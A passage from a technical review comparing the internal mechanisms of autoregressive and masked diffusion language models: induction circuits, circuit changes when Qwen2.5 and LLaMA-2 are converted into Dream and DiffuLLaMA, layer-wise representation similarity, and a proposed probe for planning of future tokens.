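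Training probably matters as well. The puzzle models learned from the same kind of sequence that the researchers tested them on. LLaDA's base model learned from text with masks scattered at random, so its training data would rarely have included a long intact prompt followed by a solid row of masks. Instruction tuning does use that arrangement, but the instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell even further, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

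Piskorz and colleagues removed most of the harm with about 1,200 steps of further training. They gave LLaDA each example twice, with different numbers of masks at the end, and penalised any difference between its predictions for the answer. The same training without this penalty did not work. They conclude that the harm comes from training rather than a limit of the architecture.

The penalty trains LLaDA to give the same answer however many blanks follow it. This is useful when the blanks are irrelevant, but it might keep the model from using them when they could help. Testing the retrained LLaDA on puzzles in which the blanks depend on one another would show whether it has learned to ignore only the irrelevant ones.

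## Comparing autoregressive and diffusion models directly

Most of the measurements so far come from one kind of model only, and they do not measure the same thing.

| | Autoregressive models | Masked diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Where information about unwritten text can be | at the words already written | at those words and at the blanks |
| What counts as future text | everything to the right of the last word | every position not yet filled, on either side |
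| Usual measures | probes for tokens two or more positions ahead, interventions | masked fraction, logit lens at blanks, steering |
| What these find by default | the next token, and later ones that the topic or common word pairs make easy to guess | each blank's own token, and any activity due to the mask symbol |
| What would go beyond the default | something computed at one position only because a later one needs it | something computed at one blank only because another needs it |

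Three studies from 2026 examine both kinds of model. None probes for future tokens, but they show how information reaches a blank and how much a diffusion model keeps from an autoregressive one.

### Copying a word into a blank from either side

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) compares small autoregressive and diffusion transformers trained with the same architecture, data and number of steps. The models have one to three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. The paper studies induction, in which a model finds an earlier passage that matches the current one and copies the corresponding word from it.

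Suppose a text contains "scored a late goal" and, further on, "scored a □ goal". The diffusion model fills the blank in two stages. In the first layer, one attention head copies each position's left neighbour into its vector, and another head copies the right neighbour. The vectors at the blank and at "late" now both hold "a" and "goal". In the second layer, a few induction heads attend from the blank to "late", because its neighbours match, and raise that word's score for the blank.

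In an autoregressive model, induction heads can search with the visible word "a". A blank in a diffusion model contains no word, so the first layer has to supply what the induction heads search with.

To test whether the model depends on these heads, Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over texts without repetition. They used sequences of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, and measured how much the repetition raised the log probability of a hidden token. In the two-layer models they analysed in detail, this gain was 3.5 to 3.9. Replacing the left-neighbour head's output reduced the gain by 2.1 to 2.5, and replacing the right-neighbour head's output reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1.

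Another experiment used prompts with two competing passages, one matching only the text to the left of the blank and the other only the text to the right. The model gave the two candidate words nearly equal probability, and removing either head shifted the prediction towards the passage matched by the other head.

Copying works about equally well in both directions. In the original two-layer models, the score was 4.13 when the passage to copy from came before the blank and 4.07 when it came after. The comparison with the autoregressive model depends on which words near the blank are visible:

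| Two-layer model | Visible words next to the missing one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | left | 3.46 |
| Diffusion | four on the left | 2.23 |
| Diffusion | four on each side | 4.39 |

The diffusion model does better than the autoregressive model only when it can see context on both sides. Its lower score with left context alone may be partly because it had roughly a third as many tokens to predict during training as the autoregressive model. Its masking schedule hides about 36% of the tokens on average, and the training loss counts only those.

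This circuit puts information about "late" into a blank before the model fills it, and the logit lens would detect that information. The circuit involves no planning, because "late" is already visible elsewhere in the text. The result comes from random tokens and very small models, so it is unclear how much of the early information at LLaDA's or Dream's blanks comes from this kind of copying.

The same models also encode how much of the text is masked, although this number is not part of their input. After the first layer's attention, a linear probe could read the masked share from the vector at any single position, masked or visible, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91. This signal also affects predictions. When Catruna and Radoi copied it from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the prediction became less certain, by about 40% of the difference in certainty between the two texts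 on average.

If a sports feature's direction overlaps with the signal for the share of tokens still masked, the feature's activation will change over a run whatever the text is about. Zhou and colleagues' emergence curves would include that change, because they follow features only in texts that turned out to have the attribute.

### What conversion keeps and what it moves

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two autoregressive models with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Each diffusion model started from the original's weights, so Kong and colleagues could match the two part by part.

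Kong and colleagues used two tasks. They chose indirect object identification to represent local reasoning. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". They chose the number puzzle Countdown to represent planning, because the early steps of an equation have to suit its result.

Their method treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks, and an edge carries the output of one node to the input of another. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the answer. The researchers kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimates in each model. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They also calculated a centre of gravity, the average layer weighted by these estimates:

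$$\mathrm{CoG}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

Here $A_l$ is the total contribution associated with layer $l$. The counts of shared edges below follow from the published overlaps and the 30 leading edges that Kong and colleagues list for each model.

| Task and pair | Overlap | Shared edges among 1,000 | Shared edges among the leading 30 | Centre of gravity before and after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
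| Names, Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | about 324 | 3 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Names, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | about 162 | 20 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | about 16 | 12 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | about 62 | 3 | 17.1, 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the autoregressive circuit for names but discards it for Countdown, where the computation moves to early layers. As further evidence, they report that removing the shared edges in the names task reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The shared edges clearly matter, but edges that rank highly in both models are probably stronger than average, so a fairer control would remove unshared edges of similar strength.

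The leading edges support this account for LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, which share 20 in the names task and three in Countdown. They contradict it for Qwen2.5 and Dream, which share only three in the names task but 12 in Countdown, where, on this account, Dream abandons the inherited circuit. Conversion seems to have kept many of Qwen2.5's strongest Countdown edges and replaced the weaker ones.

Dream's centre of gravity of 4.8 on Countdown can also mislead, because most of its leading edges are far from layer 5. Of the 30 leading edges, 13 lie within the first layer and 16 start in layers 21 to 27. In Qwen2.5, only two lie within the first layer. Dream still uses its late layers, but it mainly adds edges in the first layer, most of which carry the input into attention heads.

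Catruna and Radoi's circuit suggests a reason. A converted model needs its first layer to move information about neighbouring tokens into each blank, which Qwen did not need to do. That would shift the centre of gravity towards the input even if the model did no planning.

The two tasks also differ in how many blanks the model fills. In the names task, the diffusion model fills a single blank in one step, which is almost the same as predicting the next token. In Countdown, it fills 12 or 13 blanks in as many steps. The contrast that Kong and colleagues attribute to local and global reasoning could therefore come from the number of blanks. Testing a task with one blank that requires planning, or one with many blanks that doesn't, would help distinguish these explanations.

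They checked their classification of the tasks by measuring Dream's uncertainty about a token both with only the preceding text visible and with the rest of the sequence visible too. The extra text lowered the entropy from 1.28 to 0.86 in Countdown but raised it from 3.44 to 4.19 in the names task. Extra context can't increase an ideal predictor's uncertainty on average, so the increase in the names task probably reflects a weakness in Dream's estimates rather than a property of the task.

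Kong and colleagues also found that a few attention heads in Qwen and LLaMA-2 strongly favour particular names. On their measure of how far names dominate a component's top tokens, Qwen scored 0.90 and Dream 0.31, while LLaMA-2 scored 0.89 and DiffuLLaMA 0.05. They conclude that converting a model to diffusion spreads a task over more components, each with a weaker role.

None of this measures whether a model represents the later parts of an equation in advance. One stated aim of the study was to test whether neurons in the converted models encode future target tokens, but it reports only broad categories of neurons. In DiffuLLaMA's first five layers, the most common category on Countdown was "synonyms for happiness or joy", which casts doubt on the automatic labels. The study shows that conversion changes how the models compute their answers, but its measurements are not enough to establish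 its conclusion that these changes support "non-sequential global planning".

### How much each layer changes a vector

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5 without reference to particular tasks or tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between a position's vectors in consecutive layers:

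$$\mathrm{sim}=\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}$$

A value of 1 means the layer did not change the vector's direction. The same measure was used to compare neighbouring positions within a layer.

In LLaDA, the similarity between consecutive layers stays above 0.95 through about the first 13 layers, then falls to its lowest in layers 24 to 31. Neighbouring positions also have very similar vectors in the first half of the network. In Dream and Qwen2.5, the similarity between layers drops as early as layers 2 to 6, and neighbouring positions differ noticeably at every depth. The curves for these two models follow each other closely.

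Goel and colleagues interpret LLaDA's pattern as a sign of global representations, which combine information from the whole text, but cosine similarity can't establish that. A vector that barely changes over 13 layers may already contain a summary of the text, or it may have received very little information. Neighbouring positions could also have similar vectors because they share the mask symbol, though that can't be the whole explanation, since Dream uses mask symbols too.

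The researchers also removed layers to see how much the models needed them. They skipped the layers that changed the vectors least, never two in a row, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. These are averages over two sets of maths problems and two of programming problems:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA, instruction-tuned | Dream, base | Dream, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned |
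|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

LLaDA still works without six of its 32 layers, while the other models fail almost completely when they lose six of 28. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust than Qwen2.5, but they compare Dream's base model with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. When both models are instruction-tuned, Dream is no more robust, and with four layers missing it does worse.

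LLaDA's early redundancy has been attributed to diffusion training, but LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and architecture, and it is the only large model in the comparison trained from scratch as a diffusion model. The similarity between Dream and Qwen2.5 is better evidence because Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5. Even after diffusion training, Dream's layers change its vectors by about as much as Qwen2.5's do.

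This is compatible with the differences that Kong and colleagues found between the same two models. Cosine similarity measures how much a layer changes a vector, while their edges identify which changes affect a particular answer. Two models can change their vectors by the same amount at each layer and still compute different things.

### How much of Dream's delay comes from Qwen

No attribute features emerge in Dream before the last quarter of a run. Zhou and colleagues think this is likely because Dream was derived from an autoregressive model, and they suggest it inherited a tendency to settle tokens late.

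Dream inherited a good deal from Qwen2.5, including the one-position shift in its predictions, the layer profile that Goel and colleagues measured, and many of the strongest connections for Countdown. But Qwen is autoregressive, so it has no denoising steps and no late stage of a run for Dream to inherit. Dream could inherit a tendency to settle predictions in late layers, but LLaDA does that too. Qwen should also represent the topic when it processes text about a striker, without needing the rest of the text. Dream's origin therefore gives no obvious reason for its sports features to stay flat through three quarters of a run.

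Dream and LLaDA also differ in architecture, training data and the order in which they fill blanks, any of which could affect the timing. Zhou and colleagues also had Dream generate its 64 tokens in 256 steps, four times as many steps as LLaDA took.

The number of steps could explain the delay on its own. Under an even schedule, if all 64 positions are still blank at step $k$ (counting from 0), the expected number of tokens to fill in that step is

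$$n_k=\frac{64}{256-k}$$

At the first step, $n_k$ is 0.25. Dream ranks its blanks by entropy and fills the best-ranked ones, so it must fill a whole number of them at each step. If it rounds down, it fills nothing until $n_k$ reaches 1 at step 192, then fills one position per step until the end.

Step 192 is exactly three quarters of the way through, which is where Dream's features begin to emerge. Rounding down would therefore account for the whole delay. Dream receives no noise level as input, so its vectors don't change while the sequence stays the same, and no feature can rise. Rounding down would also explain the long stretch in which Dream's masked fraction stays near 0.5.

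This explanation depends on how the software rounds, and on whether the runs that tracked emergence were 64 tokens long, like the steering runs. Researchers could easily check it by running Dream with 64 steps, or by plotting its features against the number of filled positions instead of the step number. If the delay disappears, it has nothing to do with Qwen. If it remains, DiffuLLaMA would be the next model to test, because a delay caused by starting from an autoregressive model should appear there too.

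Another result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that origin matters less than the training loss. The average similarity of SAE features was 0.23 between Dream and MDLM, and 0.15 between LLaDA and MDLM. If origin mattered most, LLaDA should be closer to MDLM than Dream is, since LLaDA and MDLM were both trained from scratch as diffusion models.

### A like-for-like test

A direct comparison would give a model and its converted version the same text and probe both for the same later token. None of the three studies did this. Kong and colleagues had suitable pairs but did not probe for later tokens. Catruna and Radoi matched their models closely but trained them separately and measured only predictions. The comparison described below is therefore a proposal.

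Qwen2.5-7B and Dream are convenient to compare, partly because Dream's predictions are shifted. Suppose both models receive "The striker scored", and Dream also receives three blanks. The target is "goal" at position 6.

| Position | Token that Qwen's training rewards here | Token that Dream's training rewards here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (The) | striker | none, since "striker" is visible |
| 2 (striker) | scored | none, since "scored" is visible |
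| 3 (scored) | a | a |
| 4 (blank) | no such position | late |
| 5 (blank) | no such position | goal |
| 6 (blank) | no such position | the token after "goal", if masked |

Position 3 allows the fairest comparison because both models see the same words to its left and use its vector to predict "a". Information about "goal" in that vector would go beyond the immediate task in both models. Dream is trained to predict "goal" from its vector at position 5, so finding "goal" there would only confirm that training worked. Finding it at position 4, where Dream predicts "late", would be more interesting.

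Researchers would train a separate probe for each model, layer and position on many texts, always with the same number of visible words and the same distance to the target. They would also train a baseline that receives only the visible words. For position $i$, the gain over the baseline in $N$ test texts is

$$G_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum\Big[\log_2 p_{\text{probe}}(x_6\mid v_i)-\log_2 p_{\text{base}}(x_6\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)\Big]$$

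If the baseline gives "goal" a probability of 1/16 and the probe gives it 1/4, the gain for that text is 2 bits.

The baseline should have a fixed, modest size and be the same for both models. Both models compute all their vectors from the visible words, so no vector can contain more information about "goal" than those words do, and a perfect baseline would match or beat every probe. The test can therefore only show how much a model has already computed about "goal", compared with what a simpler predictor can get from the same words.

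If conversion moves preparation into the blanks, the gain at position 3 should be smaller in Dream than in Qwen, with a compensating gain at position 4. If Dream still prepares the way Qwen does, the gain at position 3 should be about the same in both. Ordinary prose may show little in either case, because Ma and Rui's probes lost the signal within eight tokens. Couplets would be better, with the rhyme word as the target and the line break as the last visible position.

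To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would then have to replace the vector at position 3 or 4 with one from another text and check whether the prediction for "goal" changes. In Dream, they would have to do this within a single pass.

Even this pair isn't perfectly matched, since Dream has trained on 580 billion more tokens than Qwen. Training Qwen2.5 further on the same text with its original left-to-right loss would remove that difference, but would take much more compute than the probes.
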